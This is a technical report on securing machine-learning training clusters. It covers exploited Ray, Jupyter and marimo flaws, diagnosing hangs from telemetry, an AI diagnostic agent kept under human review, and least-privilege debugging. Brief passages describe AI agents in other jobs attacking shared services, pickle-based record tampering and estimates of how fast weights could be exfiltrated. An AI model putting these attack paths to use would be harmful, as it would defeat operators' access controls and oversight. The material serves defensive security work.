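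The campaign's best-known figure, 230,000, is Oligo's count of Ray servers exposed to the internet, though some summaries give it as the number of compromised servers. Elsewhere Oligo's report gives the count as "over 200,000". Oligo had confirmed only a portion of these as vulnerable or compromised, and some were honeypots, decoy servers that researchers put online to record attacks. The growth is also uncertain, because Lumelsky and Elbaz compare the new figure with "the few thousand" they saw originally, while a caption to their chart describes a tenfold increase, which would mean about 20,000 earlier. Not all of these servers are training clusters, because companies also use Ray to prepare data and run finished models.

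### A flaw that worked through the browser

CVE-2025-62593 affected developers who ran Ray on their own machines. Nobody on the internet could connect to Ray there directly, but the developer's browser could because it ran on the same machine. Ray tried to reject requests from browsers, but a malicious web page could bypass the check in Firefox and Safari, though not in Chrome. Saglam, writing for Anyscale, which develops Ray, says that just visiting such a page or loading a malicious advertisement could let an attacker run commands on the developer's machine. OSV's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) rates the vulnerability's severity at 9.4 out of 10.

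This flaw weakens the argument that a closed network is enough protection, since a Ray instance that listens only on loopback is about as closed as a networked program can be. A malicious page could probably also have reached an unpatched cluster through port forwarding, which gives the cluster's dashboard a local address on the researcher's laptop.

Ray 2.52.0 fixed the flaw and added an optional login token, which a web page cannot read or guess. piwheels' *ray*, a list of package releases, dates this version to 21 November 2025, three days after Oligo's report. Saglam dates it to 26 November, the day the developers disclosed the flaw.

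The token was off by default, and security researchers catalogued that default as a separate flaw. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-34351*, anyone with network access to a cluster running 2.52.0 with default settings could still submit jobs and run code. Saglam writes that for users of older versions "upgrading is the entire remediation". This is true for the browser flaw, but an upgraded server exposed to the internet without a token is as open as it was in 2023.

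On 28 November 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recorded demonstration code for the browser flaw but no attacks, and judged that attackers could not easily automate the method, according to CIRCL's *FKIE CVE-2025-62593* (2025). On 17 August 2026, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. It gave federal civilian agencies until 20 August to act, which The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* calls one of the tightest deadlines CISA sets.

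Some of the recorded attempts could not have worked. RondoDox, a botnet (a network of hijacked machines), tries a long list of published flaws against every server it finds. GajShield's *CISA adds one known exploited vulnerability to catalog* reports an observation by the security company Bitsight that the botnet's requests to Ray were labeled as coming from a browser, so Ray's old check would have rejected them. Bitsight's *RondoDox Botnet* includes a sample request to a different product with the same kind of label, which makes the mistake plausible. CISA may well have had evidence of other, successful attacks, but the number of attempts is a poor measure of how many machines attackers took over.

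### Has the login become the default?

In May 2026, Ray's *Token Authentication* still gave "disabled" as the default. Version 2.59, released on 2 October 2026, began to change this by turning token authentication on by default for clusters on a single machine, with an exception. On most multi-node clusters, the operator still has to turn it on.

| Ray version | Cluster on one machine | Cluster of many nodes |
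|---|---|---|
| Before 2.52 | No token available | No token available |
| 2.52 to 2.58 | Off unless the operator turns it on | Off unless the operator turns it on |
| 2.59 and 2.60 | On when a Python script starts the cluster | Operator must set it up |
| 2.61 (planned) | On | On |

The exception in 2.59 is a cluster started from the command line. If the machine already has a token, Ray uses it. If not, the cluster starts without requiring a login and prints a warning, which an operator may miss. In 2.61, the same command will not start a cluster until a token exists. In late November 2026, the newest version on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, was 2.60.1.

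Teams are also slow to move to new versions. pepy.tech's *ray*, a page of download statistics, shows that the eight most downloaded versions made up about 53% of downloads over a recent quarter. All eight were in the range 2.53 to 2.58, so they had the fix for the browser flaw but not the new default. This is weak evidence about which versions run on real clusters, because version 2.59 was only about three weeks old at the time and automated tests account for some of the downloads.

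Requiring a token may also tempt people to turn off token authentication. In 2.59, a node without the matching setting can't join a cluster whose first node has a token. From 2.61, a mismatch anywhere stops the connection. An operator with a job waiting can either copy the token to every node or set one variable to "disabled" on all of them.

Every node and user of a cluster shares the same token, which does not expire. It crosses the network unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption, which the developers recommend. The token keeps strangers out but does not show which user submitted a job. Someone who leaves the team with a copy can keep using it, if they can still reach the cluster, until the operator restarts the cluster with a new token.

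### Open notebooks

*Exposed Jupyter Notebooks Targeted to Deliver Cryptominer* (Gould, 2025) describes a similar campaign against notebooks. Attackers looked for misconfigured Jupyter servers that had been left open and tried to install mining software on them, with separate versions for Windows and Linux. The software mined nine cryptocurrencies. On Linux, it also scheduled itself to restart at regular intervals.

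Gould's team at the security company Darktrace saw the campaign on its own honeypots, so the report doesn't show how many real notebooks the attackers reached. The same attackers targeted web servers running PHP, and other researchers had already seen similar methods used against network gateways and Korean web servers. The attackers apparently had no special interest in research and targeted notebooks as machines that could run their program.

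Marimo, a newer alternative to Jupyter, had a login, but its built-in terminal did not require it, so anyone who could connect to an affected server could open a shell. One attacker who broke in immediately looked for credentials. The developers published the flaw, later numbered CVE-2026-39987, on 8 April 2026 at 21:50 UTC and recommended an update. Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) reports that the first attempt on its honeypots came 9 hours and 41 minutes later. In New York, the advisory appeared just before 6 p.m. and the attack came at about 3:30 the next morning.

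The attacker first ran a short test, then came back and looked around by hand. In a third session, lasting less than three minutes, they opened a file of fake cloud keys that Sysdig had planted and searched for SSH keys. About an hour later they returned and read the same file again. They didn't install a cryptominer or set up a way to keep their access.

Sysdig, which sells cloud security, suggests that attackers now use AI to turn advisories into working attacks. That could explain the speed, but the flaw was also simple, and the advisory had named the unprotected part of the program. Sysdig itself thought a person had done the exploring. Only one internet address exploited the flaw in the first 12 hours, while 125 others scanned the honeypots without going further. Even one is enough to show that an unpatched notebook was in danger overnight, although marimo is much less widely used than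 the software attackers usually scan for.

### Which defaults would have stopped these attacks

Notebook and dashboard servers would prevent most of these break-ins if, by default, they listened only on the machine's own loopback address and required a login for every function that can run code.

| Case | Loopback only | Login required |
|---|---|---|
| Open Jupyter servers | Stops it | Stops it |
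| Both ShadowRay campaigns | Stops them | Stops them |
| Ray's browser flaw | No help | Stops it |
| Marimo's terminal | Stops outsiders | Works only if the terminal checks the login |

Both defaults are needed because the flaws in Ray and marimo each got past one of them. Jupyter's history suggests that good defaults are not enough, since notebooks usually end up without a token because somebody changed a setting. Ray's plan to refuse to start is stronger than a warning because the operator has to turn the login off deliberately on every node.

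Sysdig notes that research teams often install notebooks outside the normal security review and give them broad access to cloud accounts. Credentials restricted to one folder of data would have limited the damage after a break-in. Gould also recommends shutting down idle servers automatically, which would have helped with any notebook that someone opened briefly and forgot.

### Does this apply to a laboratory's training cluster?

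None of these cases shows an outsider reaching a leading laboratory's production training cluster. Lumelsky and Elbaz say that many exposed Ray servers belong to start-ups, research laboratories and companies running AI in the cloud, but name none of them. The Jupyter and marimo evidence comes from honeypots that researchers set up. A well-run training cluster has no public addresses, so scanning the internet would not find its dashboards.

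Saglam warns that every machine and service inside the network boundary is in effect authorised to submit work to the cluster, including a researcher's infected laptop on the company network, a compromised monitoring service and an AI agent running in another job. OpenAI's agents showed in 2026 that a workload without direct internet access can still attack a service it shares with others. If that service were a Ray cluster that didn't require a token, the intruder could run code on its nodes without stealing a password or escaping a container.

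## How much can be diagnosed without logging in?

Any service that lets researchers run code on a cluster may also let an intruder do so, so a cluster is safer when fewer people need such a service. Telemetry, the measurements a job records and sends out while it runs, can replace many logins. Current tools use it to locate many hung and slow ranks within seconds or minutes. They help much less with wrong numerical results, new kinds of fault and questions nobody planned for.

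### What Flight Recorder keeps

Flight Recorder, a part of PyTorch, makes each rank keep a list of its latest collective operations in the node's main memory. The list holds 2,000 entries by default, and once it is full, each new entry replaces the oldest. According to PyTorch's *Flight Recorder*, a post with examples from Meta, each entry records the type of operation, the size and type of the data, the Python call stack that led to the operation, and how far the operation has got. Each entry also has a number that rises by one with every operation in the same group of ranks. All ranks in a group must perform the same operations in the same order, so number 1,200 should refer to the same operation on every rank.

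On each rank, a watchdog timer checks whether operations finish. If one takes longer than the limit, 10 minutes by default, the watchdog stops the job with an error, and Flight Recorder can write every rank's list to a file. Because a hung rank may not detect the problem, the rank that times out signals the others through a separate network channel, and a helper thread on each rank writes the file. Meta gets files from every rank in nearly all of its timeouts. An analysis program then lines up the files by group and operation number and lists each operation that some ranks did not join or joined with different settings.

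With its default settings, Flight Recorder doesn't remove the need to log in. According to PyTorch's tutorial, it writes no files on a timeout unless the team turns that on. Even then, it saves them by default to a temporary folder, normally on each node's own disk, so someone has to log in to collect them. A team can instead choose a shared folder or supply its own code to send the records elsewhere. Meta has turned on the files for all jobs in most of its training systems, and its software collects them when a job ends.

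### Why the first rank to report is rarely the cause

Each rank's watchdog times only the operations that rank has requested. A missing rank never requested the operation the others are waiting in, so it has no timer running, and the first error comes from one of the waiting ranks. The call stack printed with that error doesn't help either, because it shows the watchdog, not the training code.

The error may even name the wrong operation. In one case at Meta, GPUs were stuck in two versions of an exchange in which every rank sends different data to every other rank. The engineers first tried to work out why the ranks had chosen different versions, but the recorded call stacks showed two separate exchanges, one after the other. Wrong data sizes in the first had let some ranks finish it too soon and move on to the second while the rest stayed behind.

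A longer time limit would not have helped, and Meta finds that it rarely does, because almost all its timeouts happen when ranks get out of step, not when an operation is merely slow. More than 60% of the timeouts were caused by code running on the CPUs, such as a stalled read or a rank that took a different branch. Network and hardware faults caused 20–30%. These figures come from three systems for training recommendation models and only one for language models. However, *CCL-D* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar share at Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment service Alipay, where it attributes 29.3% of hangs to hardware.

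### The eight-rank hang, solved from the records

In the eight-rank hang described earlier, a researcher identified rank 5 as the missing rank by logging in to both nodes and comparing call stacks. Suppose instead that Flight Recorder was on, and that the program performs one AllReduce per step, with the operation number matching the step number. The files would show this:

| Rank | Node | Operation 1,199 | Operation 1,200 |
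|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | Completed | Joined, not completed |
| 1 | A | Completed | Joined, not completed |
| 2 | A | Completed | Joined, not completed |
| 3 | A | Completed | Joined, not completed |
| 4 | B | Completed | Joined, not completed |
| 5 | B | Completed | No entry |
| 6 | B | Completed | Joined, not completed |
| 7 | B | Completed | Joined, not completed |

The analysis program would list operation 1,200 with rank 5 missing. Without logging in, the researcher can look up where rank 5 was running, take node B out of the next job and keep node A. PyTorch's *Debugging Hangs with Flight Recorder Using TorchComms and Debug Server* describes a similar case with two ranks, one of which is deliberately put to sleep after four operations. The analysis program correctly lists the sleeping rank as missing from the fifth.

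The records do not show why rank 5 is missing. Its last entry is for the AllReduce it completed in step 1,199, and the call stack in that entry dates from then. The researcher needs rank 5's current stack to learn that it is waiting for a file. PyTorch's developers therefore recommend collecting stacks from every rank along with the records.

Operation numbers can distinguish two ranks that are in different passes of the same loop, even though their stacks are identical. If all ranks have joined the same operation and none has completed it, there is no missing rank to find, which suggests a network fault but doesn't identify the machine.

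### A debug server inside the job

PyTorch can also collect the current stacks. *Distributed Debug Server*, a post on the PyTorch developers' forum, describes a small web server that runs on every rank of a job. Rank 0 also runs a web page where users can request Python call stacks, stacks of compiled code from py-spy, Flight Recorder's lists, and profiles (detailed timings of what the program and the GPU are doing) from all ranks at once. A later addition covers helper processes, so it should also find stuck data loaders. The developers have tried simple requests on 100,000 ranks and expect large outputs to be much slower. The server can also save stacks and records to files automatically every few seconds.

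For the eight-rank hang, one request would return the table of stacks that the researcher previously assembled by hand.

But the debug server is also a way into the job. Its developers intend it only for trusted networks and warn that they did not design it to be secure. The server on each rank accepts connections on all of the node's network addresses, and PyTorch's example starts it with a port number and no password. Ray's dashboard was similarly open before Ray had a login token. The debug server's standard tools are less dangerous than Ray's because they return stacks and timings and do not run whatever a visitor submits, but a visitor could still slow the run by repeatedly requesting large profiles. The developers also encourage teams to add their own tools, and a tool that ran any command it received would turn the server into a shell.

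So in practice, anyone whose machine can reach the server's ports can query it. The security guide for vLLM, a program for running trained models, advises users to let only trusted hosts reach the ports that PyTorch opens for communication between ranks. The same precaution makes sense here, but "trusted" may cover too many people on a cluster where all teams share one internal network. A stricter arrangement would let only the job's own nodes reach the ports and have the server save its files to a folder that authorized people can read. Researchers could then no longer request a profile on demand.

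### Finding the rank automatically

Gu and colleagues counted 91 interruptions over three months on a cluster of 1,000 GPUs. Slow and hung jobs made up 35% of the interruptions but took 59% of the time engineers spent on diagnosis, about 70 hours. Several companies have therefore built systems that read telemetry continuously instead of waiting for a timeout.

In a real job, each rank belongs to several groups, and a stall in one group spreads to the others. Suppose the eight ranks first exchange data within their node and then in pairs across nodes: 0 with 4, 1 with 5, 2 with 6, and 3 with 7. Rank 5 stalls before the exchange within node B. Ranks 4, 6 and 7 wait for it there, while ranks 0 to 3 finish their exchange on node A and wait for their partners. Anyone who looked only at the pairs would conclude that all four ranks on node B were missing.

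Salpekar and colleagues handle this at Meta with a tool that works out which operations are waiting for which others. The four pair exchanges cannot finish until the exchange within node B does, and that exchange is not waiting for any other operation. The tool then looks for ranks missing from node B's exchange and finds only rank 5. It reads fresh records from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds.

Sometimes no rank is missing because the fault lies inside the exchange. At ByteDance, a GPU became defective during training, and all ranks got stuck at almost the same moment without an error. The timeout ten minutes later did not identify the faulty machine. Engineers reproduced the fault only after training a small model on several machines for more than six hours. For such cases, ByteDance's *Mycroft* divides each exchange into the small pieces of data that the network carries, and tracks how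 many of them the GPU has prepared and the network adapter has sent. The component that falls behind is probably the cause.

Ant Group's CCL-D similarly counts the individual sends and receives on each GPU. If every rank has joined the operation and all are stuck, CCL-D picks the rank with the fewest. For slow jobs, it compares how long each rank spent in the same exchange:

P = (T_max − T_min) / (T_max − T_base)

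Here T_max and T_min are the longest and shortest times any rank spent in the exchange, and T_base is the normal time. Suppose an exchange normally takes 10 milliseconds, but in a slow step the times range from 11 to 50. P is then 39/40, or about 0.98. One rank arrived late and barely had to wait, so the delay came from its computation. If the times range from 45 to 50, P is 5/40, or about 0.13. Every rank was slow, which suggests the network. CCL-D treats values above about 0.6 as slow computation and values below about 0.4 as slow communication.

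| System | Company | Time to identify the rank | Results reported | Cost to the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues | Meta | Under 5 seconds per analysis on 32,000 GPUs | Right server in 97.8% of about 1,500 deliberate hangs | No slowdown; usually under 1 MB of ordinary memory per GPU |
| *Mycroft* | ByteDance | Within 20 seconds in 60% of cases | Detected every communication problem, 90% of them within 15 seconds | Less than comparable tools in a test on 32 GPUs |
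| Gu and colleagues | Ant Group | About 6 minutes for hangs, 2 for slow jobs | 28 cases diagnosed in a month, against 8 by hand in an earlier month | Up to 0.95% slower |

The companies tested their own systems, and each result has a weakness. Meta deliberately injected faults into jobs on hundreds of GPUs, and these may be easier to find than natural faults. In the 2.2% of cases that Meta's tool got wrong, it still narrowed the search to a few servers that included the faulty one. ByteDance can count only the problems it knows about.

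Before Ant Group had CCL-D, diagnosing a hang took 47 hours on average, and diagnosing a slow job took 74. Each average comes from four cases, and only three of the 36 cases in the comparison came from jobs on more than 2,048 GPUs. Still, CCL-D cut diagnosis from hours to minutes, which is too large a change to attribute to a few unusual cases. Its 0.95% slowdown is also easy to justify, because it amounts to about 12 hours over a 54-day run, while a single hang that left the job idle for two days would waste four times as much.

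False alarms are harder to judge. CCL-D waits five minutes before reporting a hang, because saving a checkpoint can take that long. On Ant Group's clusters, 97% of operations that passed the five-minute limit never recovered, so perhaps 3% of its hang alerts would be false. For slow jobs, CCL-D ignores brief disturbances unless they recur, but Gu and colleagues do not say how often it still reports a healthy rank. Salpekar and colleagues measured their tool's accuracy only on hung jobs.

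Gu and colleagues tested their system, CCL-D, against other diagnostic methods on 16 GPUs, using six kinds of fault. Comparing call stacks found all three kinds of hang but none of the slow jobs. Alibaba's C4D identified two of the six kinds, and the diagnostic service in NVIDIA's communication library identified one and sometimes raised false alarms. The test favours CCL-D because Gu and colleagues chose the faults and built CCL-D to cover them.

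Once a tool has identified a faulty machine, a person often has no reason to log in to it. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes a timeout at Meta that engineers could not explain from the training log. An analysis program combined records of collective operations with records of the underlying network traffic, and the engineers traced the fault to a broken network adapter. The job then moved to healthy nodes.

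### AI agents that read the records

Someone still has to interpret the telemetry. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 428 training failures on another company's platform, in which 89.9% needed a person to analyse logs. Engineers can read logs without a shell if the cluster sends them somewhere accessible, so automating the analysis would mainly save labour.

Meta has tried using AI agents to find the causes of timeouts. Its engineers mention "strong early results" in their @Scale abstract but give no figures.

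Amazon has published more about Plumbline, which it uses to check new models before teams train them and to trace failures. An AI agent chooses which checks to run, reads the results and proposes causes. It can use Flight Recorder, call stacks, profiles and snapshots of GPU memory as evidence. The agent cannot change the rules that decide whether a check passes. A human reviewer approves its plan and decides on critical changes. A second agent reconstructs each finding from the raw records, and the reviewer confirms the finding.

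In September and October 2026, Plumbline found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models, and Wen and colleagues say it traced all of them to their causes. But they count each cause as one problem, so the total may leave out failures that nobody could explain. The training runs were also fairly small, using at most 16 nodes of eight GPUs.

The agent can launch jobs to test its ideas, and because those jobs run code on the cluster, it has more access than it would need to read records. An agent that only read telemetry could not alter anything, but it also could not test its guesses. Amazon's setup at least keeps the agent away from the original run. Most of the recording tools slow training when their debug settings are on, so Plumbline uses those settings only in a separate rerun of the failed job.

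### Wrong numbers

Communication logs record the sizes of the data but not the values, so they seldom help diagnose numerical errors. Two kinds of test job can do part of this diagnosis without a login.

One of them looks for faulty machines. Salpekar and colleagues repeatedly run a small training job on a single server, using the same data each time and switching off the faster methods that make results vary. A healthy server should produce the same checkpoint on every run, so one that produces a different checkpoint is suspect. An engineer could submit this test like any other job. It will miss a server that returns wrong numbers only occasionally, unless the test runs long enough to catch an error.

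The other looks for errors in the software. Of Plumbline's 61 problems, 32 were silent, meaning that training continued without an error while the program trained or exported the wrong model. For one of its checks, Plumbline runs a single training step in the framework under test and again in a separate reference version on ordinary processors. It then compares the gradients for each part of the model:

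s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

g is the framework's gradient, g_ref is the reference, and the double bars mean overall size. Even two correct calculations differ slightly, so Plumbline measures how much results vary between runs and how much they change with lower numerical precision. The part fails if s is more than four times the larger of these two. If they are 0.1% and 0.5%, the limit is 2%, and a gradient that is off by 3% fails. The check tests one part at a time, so a failure also shows which part to investigate.

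Plumbline runs this check before the long run begins, using only a few of the model's layers, so it would not catch a GPU that started returning wrong numbers in week three. Meta's engineers often had to trace such faults by hand, even with telemetry that could locate a hung GPU in seconds.

### Questions that nobody planned for

Diagnosis systems apply rules drawn from faults that engineers already understand. CCL-D's six kinds of fault come from two years of incidents at Ant Group and from earlier studies, and Gu and colleagues claim nearly complete coverage only of known faults. In the 40% of cases where *Mycroft* did not identify the GPU within 20 seconds, engineers may well have had to investigate further.

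Flight Recorder also keeps only a short history. If a job performs 100 collective operations per step, 2,000 entries cover 20 steps, which is less than seven minutes at the 20-second average step time of Meta's largest jobs. That is enough to diagnose a hang, because a stuck job adds no new entries, but not enough to explain a slowdown that began an hour ago, unless the team has been saving the lists all along.

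If the right measurement is missing, the team has to change the program and restart the job. According to Salpekar and colleagues, a restart on 100,000 GPUs stops training for up to 10 minutes. Ten minutes at that scale is nearly 17,000 GPU-hours. The fault may not return after the restart, since some hangs depend on chance timing. With a shell, a researcher can examine the faulty process while it is still stuck. Telemetry also does little for a researcher who is exploring a checkpoint in a notebook and choosing each question based on the last answer.

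### What telemetry gives away

Telemetry can leak some of the secrets that a company protects by removing shells. PyTorch's sample of a Flight Recorder file includes folder and file names, function names, line numbers, the dimensions of the data and the list of ranks in each group. In a real job, the dimensions could reveal the width of the model's layers, the groups could show how the team divides the model among GPUs, and the call stacks could include the name of an unpublished method. Profiles reveal more, since they show the order and duration of nearly every calculation. The files are small enough that a limit on outgoing traffic would hardly delay them.

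Companies often send telemetry to a monitoring system that far more people can read than can log in to a training node. It would be safer to give telemetry the same access rules as the training code. Removing file names and line numbers before the telemetry leaves the cluster would also help, but engineers use those details to find bugs.

The records are weaker evidence when someone has caused the problem deliberately. Flight Recorder runs inside the training process, so anyone who can alter that process can make it write false records. It saves them in pickle, a Python format that can run code when someone opens the file, so a saboteur could use a record to attack the engineer who analyses it. A team that suspects tampering should open the records on an isolated machine and check them against logs that the job's account cannot edit.

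## Can a debugging tool be given less power than a shell?

Some faults can't be explained from telemetry alone, so a researcher has to examine the stuck process or the machine it runs on. This doesn't always require a shell, since printing a call stack is a much smaller task than running arbitrary commands. But the Linux kernel has no permission for reading only stacks. A tool that reads a stack from outside the process normally needs a permission that also gives access to the rest of the process's memory, so a team that wants a narrower tool has to build the limit itself.

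### Why reading a stack means reading everything

Py-spy runs as a separate program from the training process. It reads parts of that process's memory through the kernel, finds the Python interpreter's list of threads, and follows the addresses from one function call to the next. Each read request contains only an address and a length, so the kernel cannot distinguish a call stack from a password or a batch of training data.

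Linux has two levels of check for one process examining another. The Linux man-pages call them READ, for less dangerous operations, and ATTACH, for more dangerous ones such as attaching a debugger. Reading another process's memory requires ATTACH, as writing to it does, according to *process_vm_readv(2)*. So does reading the file that lists the kernel functions a process is in, according to *proc_pid_stack(5)*. READ is enough to open the file of a process's environment variables, where jobs often keep their credentials.

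An account can pass both checks if it runs the target process itself or holds CAP_SYS_PTRACE, one of the "capabilities" into which Linux divides root's power. CAP_SYS_PTRACE lets an account read and write the memory of arbitrary processes. Linux seems unlikely to add a capability for stacks alone, since the Linux man-pages advise kernel developers against "single-use" capabilities, partly because the kernel has room for only 64.

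Administrators can restrict attachment further with Yama, a security module with four settings. Setting 0 adds no restrictions. At 1, the default, a process can attach only to processes it started, unless the target names it as an exception. At 2, only a process with CAP_SYS_PTRACE can attach. At 3, no process can attach, so py-spy and gdb stop working even for root, and the setting can't be changed until the node restarts. None of the settings limits what an attached tool can read. Yama also doesn't affect the READ check, so even at 3 a user can still read the environment variables of their own processes.

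Perf, the standard Linux profiler, is a partial exception. The kernel takes the samples and can record the chain of function calls itself. Since Linux 5.9, monitoring a process this way depends on a separate capability, CAP_PERFMON, according to Linux man-pages' *perf_event_open(2)*. But the same capability covers options that copy the processor's registers and part of the stack into each sample. The Linux kernel's *Perf events and tool security* warns that such samples may contain sensitive data.

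Perf is also the wrong tool for many hangs because it normally samples only code that is running on a processor. Rank 5 in the earlier example was asleep, waiting for a file, so perf would have produced no samples.

### A handler inside the process

A process needs no permission to read its own memory. A team can therefore put the code that prints the stack inside the training program and let researchers see only the output.

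Python's built-in *faulthandler* module prints the file name, function name and line number of each call, up to 100 calls and 100 threads, without source code or variables. According to Python's documentation, a program can register a signal (a short notification that the kernel delivers to a process) and print the stacks of all its threads to a file whenever the signal arrives. The handler is compiled code that runs immediately, so it works even while Python is waiting for a communication library to return.

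Suppose each of the eight ranks in the earlier hang had registered a signal at start-up that makes it write its stack trace to a file in a shared folder. Someone sends the signal to all eight. Seven files show the training code waiting in the AllReduce, and rank 5's shows it in the function that reads the next batch. The researcher gets the same table as with py-spy, without anyone reading a process's memory.

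An account that can send this signal can also send the one that kills the process. A small service that sends only the harmless signal avoids this problem, as does the debug server described earlier, which returns stacks in response to network requests.

The handler must be installed before the fault, and each data loader helper process needs its own. It prints only Python functions, so it shows which line called the communication library but not where the library is stuck. A process waiting in the kernel for broken hardware may never run the handler. Anyone who can change the training code can make the handler print more, so limiting its output depends on code review.

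### What the common tools need

| Tool | Permission it needs | What else the permission allows |
|---|---|---|
| Handler inside the process | Sending a signal | Stopping or killing the process |
| py-spy | ATTACH | Reading and changing all of the process's ordinary memory |
| gdb | ATTACH | The same, and making the process run functions |
| CUDA-GDB, NVIDIA's gdb for GPU programs | ATTACH and use of the GPU | The same, plus GPU memory, including that rank's share of the weights |
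| perf | CAP_PERFMON, or a relaxed kernel setting | Sampling registers and stack memory of every process on the node |
| GPU profiler, timings only | Usually none, because it runs inside the process | Whatever the training code can do |
| GPU profiler, hardware counters | Administrator rights, or a relaxed driver setting | Inferring what other programs on the same GPU are doing |
| Kernel tracing with eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel | CAP_BPF and CAP_PERFMON | Reading the memory of the kernel and of any process it traces |

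Kernel developers have narrowed the privileges that some debugging tools need. Perf and eBPF used to depend on CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which covers so many operations that, according to the man-pages, it can plausibly be called "the new root". Linux 5.8 gave each its own capability. These capabilities still reach every process on the node, far more than a researcher needs to debug one job.

Cluster operators often relax these permissions to make the tools work. According to CoreWeave's *Profile Python applications on SUNK*, the company's Slurm containers have CAP_SYS_PTRACE by default. For profiling, CoreWeave also tells customers to run a privileged container on every node to set Yama to 0 and open perf to all users. Both settings apply to the whole node, including jobs that nobody is profiling. CoreWeave warns against leaving the container running and tells customers to remove it afterwards, but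 both settings stay in place until someone changes them back or the node restarts.

### Fixed read-only commands

The kernel can't limit a tool to reading call stacks, but a trusted program can hold the broader permission and return only the stacks. A researcher gives the program a job number. The program checks that the job is theirs, runs py-spy on every rank and sends back the output. Google's safe proxies apply the same principle to production services.

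The Linux kernel's guide describes a simple way to do this for perf. An administrator attaches the capabilities to the perf program file and lets only one group of users run it. Members of the group can then do anything perf can do, but their own shells don't have the capabilities.

A wrapper is only as restrictive as the options it allows. Py-spy has an option that prints the local variables of each function, which could include a password. Its recording command writes to any file the user names, so running it as root could overwrite system files. Gdb is worse because one of its commands opens a shell. When py-spy lacks permission, it prints a suggestion to rerun the command through `sudo env`, but a sudo rule permitting that would let the user run any program as root. The wrapper should therefore accept only a job number and run its own copy of py-spy from a folder that users can't edit.

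Limiting the size of each answer protects the weights well but does little to protect credentials, because a cloud key fits in a single answer. If a flawed command returned 10 KB of arbitrary memory each time, a thief would need 100 million answers to collect 1 TB of weights, which would take about three years at one answer per second.

Reading a stack can also disturb the process slightly. Attaching to a waiting process makes some of its system calls return early, and according to the man-pages, a program not written to expect this may misbehave. py-spy normally pauses the program while it reads the stack. It has an option to avoid the pause, but using it causes occasional errors and incomplete stacks.

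### Debug containers

Kubernetes containers lack CAP_SYS_PTRACE by default, so py-spy fails inside them even for root. Adding the capability means changing the container's specification, and Kubernetes then replaces the running containers, which ends the hang the researcher wanted to examine.

Debugging tools can run with limited privileges in an ephemeral container, which Kubernetes adds to a running pod without restarting anything. The container can see the same processes as one of the pod's existing containers. Its privileges depend on the security profile given to `kubectl debug`, the command that creates it. The "restricted" and "baseline" profiles don't grant CAP_SYS_PTRACE, the "general" profile does, and "sysadmin" gives the container full privileges on the node. With "restricted" or "baseline", a researcher can test network connections from inside the pod but usually can't read the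 training process's stack.

Cluster-wide policies may also block py-spy. Ray's *Profiling with py-spy* notes that the two stricter Kubernetes security standards, baseline and restricted, forbid adding CAP_SYS_PTRACE. An administrator who enforces either standard has to make an exception before py-spy will work.

In practice a debug container is often a shell. Under CoreWeave's instructions, the user opens a shell in the container and installs py-spy from the internet. The debug container targets the container that runs Slurm's node program, so the user can see the processes of every job running there. If the kernel's checks allow access to a process, the user can also reach that process's files through a link that Linux provides. The user can do less than with root on the node, but can still read the run's memory and checkpoints.

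An administrator can close most of this gap with an admission policy that allows only one approved image running one fixed command. The container then prints its stacks and exits.

### Nodes without a login

Some operating systems for cluster nodes have no shell to log in to. Talos Linux, from Sidero Labs, has neither a shell nor SSH. Administrators send requests to a service on the node, which can list processes, return the kernel log or restart the machine. Talos users with the read-only role can list files but not open them. Amazon's Bottlerocket also has no login by default, but an administrator can start a special container and use it to open a root shell on the host.

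These systems remove root logins on the host but not shells inside containers. On a Kubernetes cluster running Talos, `kubectl exec` still opens a shell in the training job, with access to the same checkpoints. A user who can start a privileged container can also recover much of what root could do. A login-free host therefore protects the machine and its other tenants if admission policies block privileged containers, but it does little to protect a run from its own researchers.

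Some repairs are slower because the GPU driver normally comes with the system image. An engineer who suspects the driver can't install another version by hand and has to build an image with the new driver and restart the node.

### Replay on a quarantined node

A researcher can also reproduce the fault on another machine. When something goes wrong, the training program saves the batch, the settings, the random state and the code version, and a job reruns the failed step on a node with no route to production storage or the internet. The researcher can then have root access and use any debugger on that node. The purpose here is to let the researcher experiment freely, though replay can also detect tampering.

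How much protection this gives depends on what the team copies to the node. If the team uses random weights of the same shape and made-up text, only the code can be stolen. Many program faults still occur with these substitutes, including mismatched data sizes, running out of memory and a rank that takes the wrong branch every time.

Faults in the learning itself usually don't reproduce with random weights. For example, one batch of corrupted text might push the loss from 2 to 6. A model with random weights and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has a loss of about ln(128,000), or 11.8, on almost any text, so the bad batch looks like every other batch. To reproduce the spike, the researcher needs the real weights on the quarantined node, which then needs the same protection against theft as the training cluster.

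Model size is another obstacle. The weights of a model with 405 billion parameters fill most of the GPU memory on a node of eight H200s. The node can repeat the forward pass, but the gradients take as much memory as the weights, so it can't run the backward pass without moving data in and out of ordinary memory. Repeating a full step at normal speed takes several quarantined nodes.

### A full shell on a drained node

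To drain a node, an administrator tells the scheduler to send it no more work and waits for its job to stop or move. The researcher can then log in as root without touching a live run.

The node may still hold the run's secrets. Before giving the researcher access, the administrator should disconnect shared storage, revoke the node's credentials, delete cached checkpoints and move the machine to a separate network. Resetting the GPUs clears any weights left in their memory, but may also clear the fault. Because the researcher had root, the administrator should reinstall the node before it rejoins the cluster.

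### Three faults

| Design | Hang | Driver fault | Loss spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed commands | Usually enough | Enough to identify it | Enough only if the program recorded the right numbers |
| Debug container with CAP_SYS_PTRACE | Enough for most, including hangs in compiled code | Fails, because the driver runs in the host's kernel | Rarely enough |
| Login-free node | Depends on the tools in the containers | Kernel log and restart only | Makes no difference |
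| Replay with substitutes | Finds faults that happen every time | Fails on a healthy node | Usually fails |
| Shell on a drained node | Too late, because the process has gone | Enough | Fails without the real weights |

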